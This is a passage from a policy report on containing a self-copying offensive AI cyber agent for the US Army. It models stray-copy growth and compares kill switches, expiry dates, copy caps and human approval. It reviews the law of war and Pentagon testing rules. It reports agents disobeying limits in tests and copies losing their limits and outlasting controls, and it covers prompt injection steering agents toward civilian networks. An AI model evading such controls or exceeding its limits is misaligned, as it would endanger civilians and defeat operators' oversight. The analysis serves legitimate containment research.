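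To bring the expected number of bystanders down to one, the check's error rate would have to fall 20-fold, to about 1 in 20,000. This would be hard to verify, because by the 3/n rule applied earlier to Stuxnet, the developers would need 60,000 trials on harmless devices without a mistake to be 95% confident.

Examining fewer devices would probably be easier. If the operators knew that all 5 targets were among 500 particular devices, the original check would hit about 0.5 bystanders on average, and only 9% of its hits would be mistakes. They would need good intelligence to know this. A National Academies report on US cyberattack capabilities noted that a successful cyberattack usually requires more intelligence than a physical attack.

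A second check could help even more. If it had the same error rates and failed for unrelated reasons, the two checks together would wrongly approve about 0.02 bystanders on average and still approve 4.9 of the 5 targets. Asking the same AI model twice would not achieve this, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. Combining a fixed rule with the model's judgement might come closer.

Mistakes would also cluster, which the average of 20 doesn't show. Because the copies share blind spots, they could hit no machines by mistake in one network and hundreds in the next.

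### A worked example: stray copies

These figures are also invented. A stray is a copy outside the systems the operator intended. R is the average number of new strays that each stray makes before it stops working or somebody removes it. If there are 10 strays at the start, they make 10 × R new ones on average, those make 10 × R², and so on. Each round of copying is a generation.

When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and the expected total, including the original 10, is 10/(1 − R). That gives 20 copies when R = 0.5 and 100 when R = 0.9. When R is above 1, each generation is larger on average, and the expected total after n generations is 10 × (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(R − 1). For R = 1.2, that is about 320 copies after 10 generations and 2,250 after 20.

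The growth ends because copies find fewer free vulnerable machines as they spread, so each copy makes fewer new ones on average. In a simple model where strays choose machines at random and nobody removes the software, an outbreak with R = 1.2 starts to shrink once it has infected a sixth of the vulnerable machines, and typically ends after reaching about 31% of them. Patching and clean-up would stop it sooner. Without them, the shrinking supply of vulnerable machines is a weak safeguard, since an outbreak among a million such machines would still typically reach about 310,000.

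A limit on copying can therefore be useful even if it often fails. A rule that blocked a quarter of new strays would lower R from 1.2 to 0.9, and the outbreak would end after about 100 copies on average. A rule that blocked half would lower R to 0.6 and the average total to 25. The limit on the payload needs to be much more reliable, because a single failure could shut down a hospital.

R would be hard to measure in a trial. If the number of new copies varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution), a single stray with R = 1.2 has a 69% chance of starting a chain that dies out by itself. Testers who saw one stray disappear could easily conclude that the software was safe. With 10 strays, the chance that every chain dies out is about 2%.

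### What each limit assumes

A post on reducing civilian harm from cyber operations by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) lists kill switches and geofencing among the "well-known safeguards". Geofencing confines a weapon's effects to particular network addresses. The post recommends setting such limits before deployment, to suit the situation. Seven kinds of limit seem relevant to ECHOTRIBBLE.

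**Target checks** work only if the operator can describe the target in a way that fits almost nothing else. Stuxnet's makers could do this because few places had equipment like Natanz's. Target checks are the main safeguard against an agent attacking the wrong system. They do not stop the agent from copying itself, and they only partly protect systems along its route, because an old device can crash when the agent merely connects to it.

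Even when a check correctly identifies a machine, civilians may depend on that machine, as with the water utility's computer in Hyrum Anderson's example. According to the National Academies report, the indirect effects of cyberattacks usually matter more than the direct ones. A good check would therefore have to establish what else depends on the machine, which the agent may be unable to find out from inside the network.

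**Permitted network ranges** can fail because an address often does not show whose machine it is. Organisations around the world number their internal devices from the same few blocks of addresses, so a radar station's address in one network may belong to a receptionist's PC in another. Cloud providers also move addresses between customers. Tying the range to something unique to the target's network would be safer, because it could limit both spread and attacks on the wrong machines, but it would not protect a civilian system inside the range.

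**Caps on copies** require the operator to estimate roughly how many copies the mission needs. The details of the cap also matter a great deal, as Stuxnet's limit on USB infections failed to contain it partly because each new copy could restart the count. If each copy may make three more, but copying must stop after four generations, one original can produce at most 120 copies (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). This rule works without contact between copies, because each copy only has to track its own generation. A cap limits continued spread and gives the agents fewer chances to make mistakes, but it cannot prevent any particular mistake.

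**Expiry dates** work only if the device's clock is right and the operator chooses a short enough period. In the example with R = 1.2, if each generation takes two days, expiry after 20 days stops the outbreak at about 320 copies, and expiry after 40 days stops it at about 2,250. Stuxnet's expiry date came too late to affect the main outbreak. Expiry also does not restore a machine that the payload has already disabled.

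**Self-deletion** on completion removes only copies that finish their task, which stray copies are unlikely to do. The Army could instead have each copy delete itself on an expiry date or when it leaves the permitted range. Deletion would still destroy evidence, which could make it even less likely that anyone notices stray copies in time.

**A remote stop order** depends on somebody noticing a problem and on the order reaching every copy. WannaCry's accidental kill switch worked only where the worm could contact a web address. A military version would also need protection against misuse, because an opponent who learned how to send the order could disarm the weapon. IAPS suggests a hidden trigger that only the operator knows, but acknowledges that delivering it secretly would be difficult.

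**Human approval before the payload acts** depends on a person having enough information to recognise a mistake. In the example with 20,000 devices, the person would receive about 25 requests, of which 20 should be refused. Someone who caught 90% of the mistakes would let through 2 attacks on bystanders instead of 20, and 25 requests are few enough to examine carefully. But approval for the payload does not control what the agent does before that point or how many copies it makes.

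The table compares the limits with the four fears that the October coverage raised. The last column shows whether each limit works when an agent is out of contact.

| Limit | Attacks the wrong system | Damages systems on its route | Copies keep spreading | Nobody notices in time | Works without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target check | Yes, if accurate | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Permitted range | Partly | Partly | Yes, if addresses are reliable | No | Yes |
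| Cap on copies | Only by reducing chances | Only by reducing chances | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expiry date | Only after the date | Only after the date | Yes, after the date | Limits how long a problem lasts | Yes |
| Self-deletion | No | No | Partly | No, and may hide evidence | Yes |
| Remote stop order | Only later attacks | Only later damage | Yes, where it arrives | No, somebody must notice first | No |
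| Human approval | Yes, if well informed | No | No | Partly | No |

### Whether copies would keep their limits

How well these limits work depends on where the developer puts them. A limit written only in an agent's instructions works only if the agent obeys it, and some agents in AISI's July tests did not obey. The limit would be safer in ordinary code that controls what the agent can do and that the agent cannot change.

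Self-copying makes this harder because the Army wants copies tailored to each type of device. If the agent writes part of each new version, it could leave out a limit or make one that doesn't work on the new device. If this happened once in every 1,000 copies, about two of the 2,250 copies in the earlier example would lose the limit directly, and their own copies would probably lack it too.

Copies without a working expiry date would also outlast the others. After a few months they might be the only ones left, even if nearly every copy had a working expiry date at first. This can happen without any copy having a goal of escaping, just as antibiotic-resistant bacteria survive a treatment that kills the rest.

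The developer could reduce the risk by putting the limits in a small, fixed component that the agent must copy unchanged, and by preventing each new copy from starting if the component is missing or altered. Engineers could test that component much more thoroughly than the agent's judgement. But they would need a version for every type of device the agent might enter, and the Army wants software that can adapt to devices it finds along the way.

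### Stealth against supervision

An agent that rarely reports is harder to stop. Suppose that 10 strays spread with R = 1.2 and each generation takes a day. Operators could learn of the problem at 22 copies if the agents report after one day, but at about 165 if they report after a week. Operators would then have to understand the report and get an order to every copy, some of which might not check for orders for another week.

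The August Just Security article recommends real-time monitoring, tamper-proof logs and a built-in way for operators to intervene or shut an agent down. It proposes these safeguards for companies that might hack foreign criminal groups on the US government's behalf, but the reasons for them apply equally to an army. ECHOTRIBBLE's known requirements conflict with these safeguards.

The best reply on the Army's behalf is that limits built into an agent beforehand, such as a target check, a cap on copies and an expiry date, work without contact with its operators, even behind an air gap. They can also act in a fraction of a second, much faster than a person. An agent with strict limits that never contacts its operators could easily be safer than one that reports often but has no limits.

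Built-in limits are a strong answer to the fear of endless spread, but a less convincing one to the fear of unwanted attacks, because they cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Suppose that an agent has a 30-day expiry date and the two sides agree to a ceasefire on day 3. On day 20, the agent finds its target, passes every check and disables it. Every limit has worked as designed, but the Army no longer wants the attack. Similarly, the limits might not protect a hospital that moved into a building whose network was on the permitted list.

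The Army could reverse the default, so that each copy stops unless it receives fresh permission every few days. A copy that lost contact would then shut down instead of continuing unsupervised. Permission could come in one short message, which would reveal less than continuous reporting. However, an opponent could stop the agent by blocking that message, and the method would rule out long missions on air-gapped networks.

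An internal monitor of the kind IAPS proposes might detect some unforeseen problems without contacting anyone. It would also shut down some agents that were behaving correctly. If it wrongly shut down 2% of copies each day, about 45% would be lost after 30 days. A commander who needed the mission to succeed would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, and nobody could raise its sensitivity again once the agents had stopped communicating.

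## The rules an Army cyber agent would have to meet

No public rule seems to specifically cover AI agents that copy themselves through other people's networks. An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE would still be subject to the law of war, a legal review of new weapons and, since July 2026, a Pentagon instruction on testing cyber weapons. The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomous weapons exempts cyber capabilities, at least in its latest public version.

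### The law of war

The law of war binds people, not weapons. The Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's guide for commanders and military lawyers, applies this principle to autonomous systems too. An Army agent would therefore not need to understand the law, but the commander who released it would need good grounds to expect its effects to be lawful.

Many of the rules on attacks appear in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts much of its content. A group of experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which applies the law to cyber operations. The manual is influential but binds no government.

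Under the rule of distinction, commanders may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. A device does not qualify merely because it shares a network with a military laptop. Since 2023 the Law of War Manual has also required commanders to presume that an object is protected unless their information indicates otherwise. The Army's June slide called nearby devices "potential targets", which suggests the opposite presumption, but the slide was written for vendors and is not a legal standard.

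The law also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The Law of War Manual gives the example of a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems. But the Tallinn experts concluded that malware like Stuxnet, which spreads widely but damages only particular equipment, does not break this rule. Because the law restricts damage much more than copying, ten thousand harmless copies of an Army agent on civilian computers might not violate the law of war, even though they would be a serious failure of containment.

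The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the two. The judgment depends on what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, so an agent could do terrible damage without anyone having broken the rule. After the break-ins of summer 2026, though, a commander could hardly claim that an agent leaving its permitted networks was unforeseeable.

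Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is wrong. An agent that rarely reports gives them little chance to learn of the mistake. They might argue that a recall was not feasible, and critics could reply that they had chosen a weapon they could not recall. The law does not clearly settle that argument.

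These rules apply in full only during armed conflict, and many cyber operations take place in peacetime. Pentagon policy requires US forces to act consistently with the main principles in other military operations too.

### Whether lost data or lost function counts as damage

Damage to civilian objects counts in assessing proportionality, but lawyers disagree about whether a computer is damaged if reinstalling its software makes it work again.

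The Tallinn experts could not agree on what counts as damage either. Most counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts. Some would also count cases that required reinstalling the operating system, and a few would count any loss of function. A majority held that data is not an object, because it is intangible. A minority worried that this left civilian records, such as tax and social security data, with too little protection.

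Governments have since taken different sides. The French defence ministry wrote in 2019 that an operation is an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similarly broad view. Israeli officials have argued that only tangible things count as objects. The US Law of War Manual does not resolve the question, but it advises that minor, brief disruptions of civilian internet service generally need not be considered in the proportionality assessment.

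A factory reset could repair the modems disabled in the Viasat attack, so the attackers did not damage them if damage requires new parts. On the French view, the attackers did damage the modems, and the assessment should include the tens of thousands of civilian customers affected. Under the narrower view, a commander could approve an ECHOTRIBBLE operation that might disable many civilian machines, as long as technicians could restore them.

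### Legal review of a weapon that adapts

Under Army Regulation 27-53, Army lawyers review new weapons, including cyber weapons. They ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether any specific rule bans it, and, most important for software, whether it is inherently indiscriminate.

The legal review sets a fairly low bar, because a weapon can pass if its users can direct it lawfully in its intended use. An agent with a working target check would probably pass. A commander still has to judge later, with legal advice, whether a particular operation is lawful, because the review does not decide that. Federal law also requires the Pentagon to give Congress quarterly summaries of its legal reviews of cyber weapons, and to notify Congress within 48 hours of using one.

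The bigger difficulty is deciding what to review. A lawyer assessing a bomb can rely on tests of its blast, because the next bomb from the same factory will behave similarly. An agent's behavior depends on the network it enters. Its vendor may replace the underlying model, and the Army wants it to produce a different version for each kind of device. A legal opinion on the version lawyers reviewed might not apply to the one that reached a hospital.

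The lawyers would do better to review the agent's limits than to try to predict its choices. They could approve the weapon only on the condition that every copy carried those limits in the same fixed component. The approval would lapse if the Army let the agent rewrite that component.

### Directive 3000.09 and its exemption for cyber

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The previous version also exempted cyber weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the exclusion still applied.

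The exclusion may since have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed in early September. In July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. No revised text seems to be public, so the exclusion is the latest known rule, but nobody outside the government can be sure that it still holds in December 2026.

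The exclusion matters because the directive contains several protections that ECHOTRIBBLE's critics would want. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Operators must also have clear ways to switch functions off. A cyber agent that met these requirements would have something like a time limit, a permitted range and a way for operators to stop it remotely.

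Removing the exclusion might not achieve all this. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review if they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and officials could argue that an agent that switches off a server qualifies. The directive also asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as CSIS points out, does not require a human in the loop. Eubank says his agents keep a human in the loop, but this is his command's practice, so he or a successor could change it.

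Some in Congress want to put parts of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase about human judgment in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the draft did not explain what that judgment would involve but would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Such reports could show how often containment fails, if the final law defined autonomous weapons broadly enough to include software.

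### The testing rule that does apply

The rule that most clearly covers ECHOTRIBBLE is *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The rule took effect on 15 July, three weeks after the Army presented the project in Augusta. It covers any code that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect, and specifically includes AI. It exempts unmodified, publicly available software, so a downloaded AI model might not need testing by itself, but the agent built around it would.

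The instruction lists more than 20 matters for testers to consider. One is collateral damage, which it defines as unintended harm or disruption to systems, people or organisations outside the target, often including civilian infrastructure or data. This definition is broader than the narrow legal view because it covers disruption and data. Testers would therefore have to consider outages like those the 2008 forum takedown caused, even if lawyers did not regard them as damage. The list also includes "co-optability", the risk that somebody else could reuse the weapon, as the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya reused EternalBlue.

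The provisions on changes may be the hardest to apply to ECHOTRIBBLE. Developers should review every modification, assess its risks and recommend whether to test again. They must also report changes in the target's environment. These provisions suit a program updated every few months, but an agent that modifies itself for each device could create hundreds of versions in a day, and the instruction does not specify whether each one counts as a modification. Evaluators must also keep assessing weapons in use with data from real operations, which is difficult if a weapon sends few messages and deletes itself.

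The instruction sets no maximum for collateral damage. A separate guidebook contains the standards and metrics, and the Pentagon limits access to it. Each military department chooses an organisation to oversee its testing, and the instruction gives the service's cyber command as an example. In the Army that would be ARCYBER, which is also buying the agents. Evaluators must be able to work independently, but ARCYBER would have an interest in the agents doing well.

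In an emergency, the head of a combatant command, one of the military's top operational headquarters, can also waive some, but not all, of the testing requirements. US Cyber Command's commander must approve the waiver if the operation falls under that command's authority. Commanders can use the request form to ask for a waiver with no time limit. Testers must still complete the skipped tests, but can do so after the weapon has been used.

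The instruction still has some value. It requires a hazard assessment that identifies possible contact with critical infrastructure before the test plan is final, though mainly to keep the tests themselves safe. It also makes the military's own cyber ranges available for free, so the Army could use them to test whether the agent avoids harming a fictional clinic.

### Who approves an operation

Even a tested and lawful weapon needs permission before each use. Under Joint Publication 3-12, the military's doctrine for cyberspace, offensive operations require a military order. A classified presidential memorandum from 2018 reportedly lets the president delegate defined authorities to the defence secretary for urgent operations. The public does not know how far down the chain of command those authorities now extend.

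The Pentagon also sorts cyberspace by ownership and control. In the testing instruction, "red space" is owned or controlled by an adversary, "blue space" is what the United States and its partners protect, and "gray space" is everything else. Most bystanders outside the United States are probably in gray space. Under the 2018 edition of the joint doctrine, an adversary's presence on a system does not by itself amount to control, so a utility does not become red space just because hackers have broken into it. An agent that followed an intruder's connections into Hyrum Anderson's water utility would need to distinguish presence from control.

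The June memorandum adds a general requirement that the military's AI be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. ECHOTRIBBLE's sparse reporting is hard to reconcile with this requirement. The Army could argue that a short message or a built-in monitor is enough, since the memorandum does not specify how often anyone must check the system. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system on its own. This makes sense in wartime, but it means that a vendor could not lawfully keep a private off switch to use if it noticed an agent attacking a hospital.

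Kraprayoon and Ee recommend requiring executive-level approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations that use very capable agents. Covert action already requires both. This would help most if the approval also covered the networks an agent might cross, because a senior official who approves only the target knows little more about the route than officials did in 2008.

### The control deficit and the need for speed

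Policy is moving towards more autonomy. The March 2026 cyber strategy promises to use agentic AI for "disruption". An official who wanted to buy a self-copying weapon could cite that promise in support, although it does not amount to White House approval of such weapons.

Four researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point are more cautious. Their paper, *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. They argue that the causes reinforce one another. Operators do not trust agents that are unreliable and easy to manipulate, so organisations delay using them. The people who write the rules then lack the experience to write good ones. Adversaries adopt the same technology, which increases the pressure to use agents before anyone has solved these problems.

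The paper asks how anyone can ensure compliance with the law of war if no human is reasoning about distinction and proportionality. But it also cites research suggesting that AI can sometimes act within the spirit of the law without a human in the loop, and that it may avoid errors people make under stress. The researchers do not oppose military AI, and they expect offensive operators to need models without the usual restrictions.

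The paper's warning about manipulation is especially relevant to spillover. AI models do not reliably separate instructions from the text they are reading, so an opponent could plant commands in a file for an agent to find. The paper cites a 2025 study that got past 12 published defences with success rates above 90%. As a rule of thumb, it recommends not giving an agent private data, untrusted material and the power to take serious actions all at once. An attacking agent would probably have all three, and an opponent might use planted text to send it towards a civilian network.

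The paper's description of agents as unable to sustain long attacks reliably is already dated, because the newest models have completed AISI's hardest cyber range. This weakens the paper's practical case for having people direct offensive agents, which rests partly on the agents' lack of skill. But it also makes the control deficit worse, because the agents' skill has improved faster than the rules.

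Army officials argue that humans are too slow. After the April exercise with 14 companies, Eubank said it was unrealistic to tell people to "patch faster", according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The exercise also led his command to work on the "risk continuum", which could give agents more freedom in wartime.

The exercise is weak evidence that defenders working at human speed would lose, because its scenario assumed they would. Executives took turns suggesting what to do, and nobody measured how a human team would have performed. Some of the companies also sell automated defences. The argument is still plausible, since an agent that breaks into a network in hours can easily do so before a team that meets once a day responds.

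According to Axios, officials said the exercise was about securing the Army's networks, not offensive use, so it does not carry over easily to offence. Even in defence, letting agents respond alone raises open "policy and legal questions", as Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, acknowledged in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

A stronger case for offensive agents is that they would let a small force do more. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that cyberattacks have had limited military value because people can develop only so many targets and run only so many campaigns at once. They think AI can remove that limit. Two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, which builds offensive agents. The paper also cites the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer's earlier finding that speed, intensity and control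 tend to trade off against one another in cyber operations. Its claim that AI can improve all three is not very reassuring about containment, because "control" here mainly means being able to repeat an attack and deter an enemy with it.

The Army can do more at once and still have people make some of the decisions. If an attack took 15.4 hours, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, and an operator needed another hour to approve the payload at the end, the attack would take about 6% longer. That delay could matter if defenders were close to finding the agent, but often it would not. Approval is much harder to arrange when the agent is behind an air gap and cannot contact the operator.

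### A worked example: the water company's server

Suppose that during a war, an Army agent has orders to disable a command server at an enemy air base. The only route it finds runs through a server at a town's water company, because one contractor maintains both networks. That server also helps control the water pumps.

The server is a civilian object. If the enemy government owns the company, the Pentagon may classify the server as red space, but government ownership does not make the server a military objective. The agent is therefore not allowed to attack it merely to clear a path. Whether the agent is allowed to pass through depends on what the commander expects to happen there.

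| Effect at the water company | Narrow view of damage | Broad view of damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes through and the server keeps working | None | None |
| The server restarts and the pumps keep running | Probably none | Possibly, but minor |
| Staff must reinstall the server's software | Disputed | Yes |
| Staff must replace the server | Yes | Yes |
| The water stops and people fall ill | Injury counts as well | Injury counts as well |

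Passing through without causing harm would probably not count as an attack, so proportionality would not forbid it, although the company might have to spend days checking that nothing was left behind. If the commander thought there was a real risk to the pumps, she would have to weigh the likely harm to the town against the value of disabling the command server. Protecting aircraft from an imminent attack might justify a small risk of a short outage, but a likely loss of water at a hospital would be much harder to justify.

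The commander also needs to consider the risk of the whole operation. If each old server has a 1% chance of failing when an agent connects to it, and copies of the agent cross 50 such servers, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%, assuming the failures are independent. A commander who judged each crossing separately might approve all 50 without considering that combined risk.

The answer could change if the enemy used the water company's server to direct its aircraft. The server might then become a military objective, but the commander would still have to consider the people who depended on the pumps. The Law of War Manual allows forces to send information through a neutral country's public communications networks, but breaking into a private company's server in that country and leaving a copy of the agent on it is much harder to defend.

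The simplest way an agent could follow these rules is to stay out of utilities unless a person had approved its entry. In this example, it would stop at the water company and ask for approval. If it could not send a message, it would have to abandon the mission. A commander who would rather let it continue has to accept the risk before launch, without knowing which utility it will reach.

### What the rules reveal about practice

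Under the rules, the Army should have a legal review, a hazard assessment, test results and an estimate of collateral damage before it uses ECHOTRIBBLE, though a commander can waive some of the tests. The Army has not published any of these, but it would probably keep most of them secret even if they were excellent, so this is not a sign that nobody has done the work.

A demanding process doesn't guarantee a good result either, as the forum takedown showed. By contrast, the planners of Glowing Symphony seem to have taken more care over allied countries than their written orders required. In both cases people's habits matter, and outsiders can rarely observe them.

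The number of waivers would be one of the few useful measures. The testing instruction requires an annual internal Pentagon report on every cyber weapon that commanders used under a waiver, including any unintended consequences. Officials could publish the number each year without naming a weapon or a target. A high number would suggest that tests are waived whenever an operation is urgent, which is also when the risk continuum would allow agents the most freedom.
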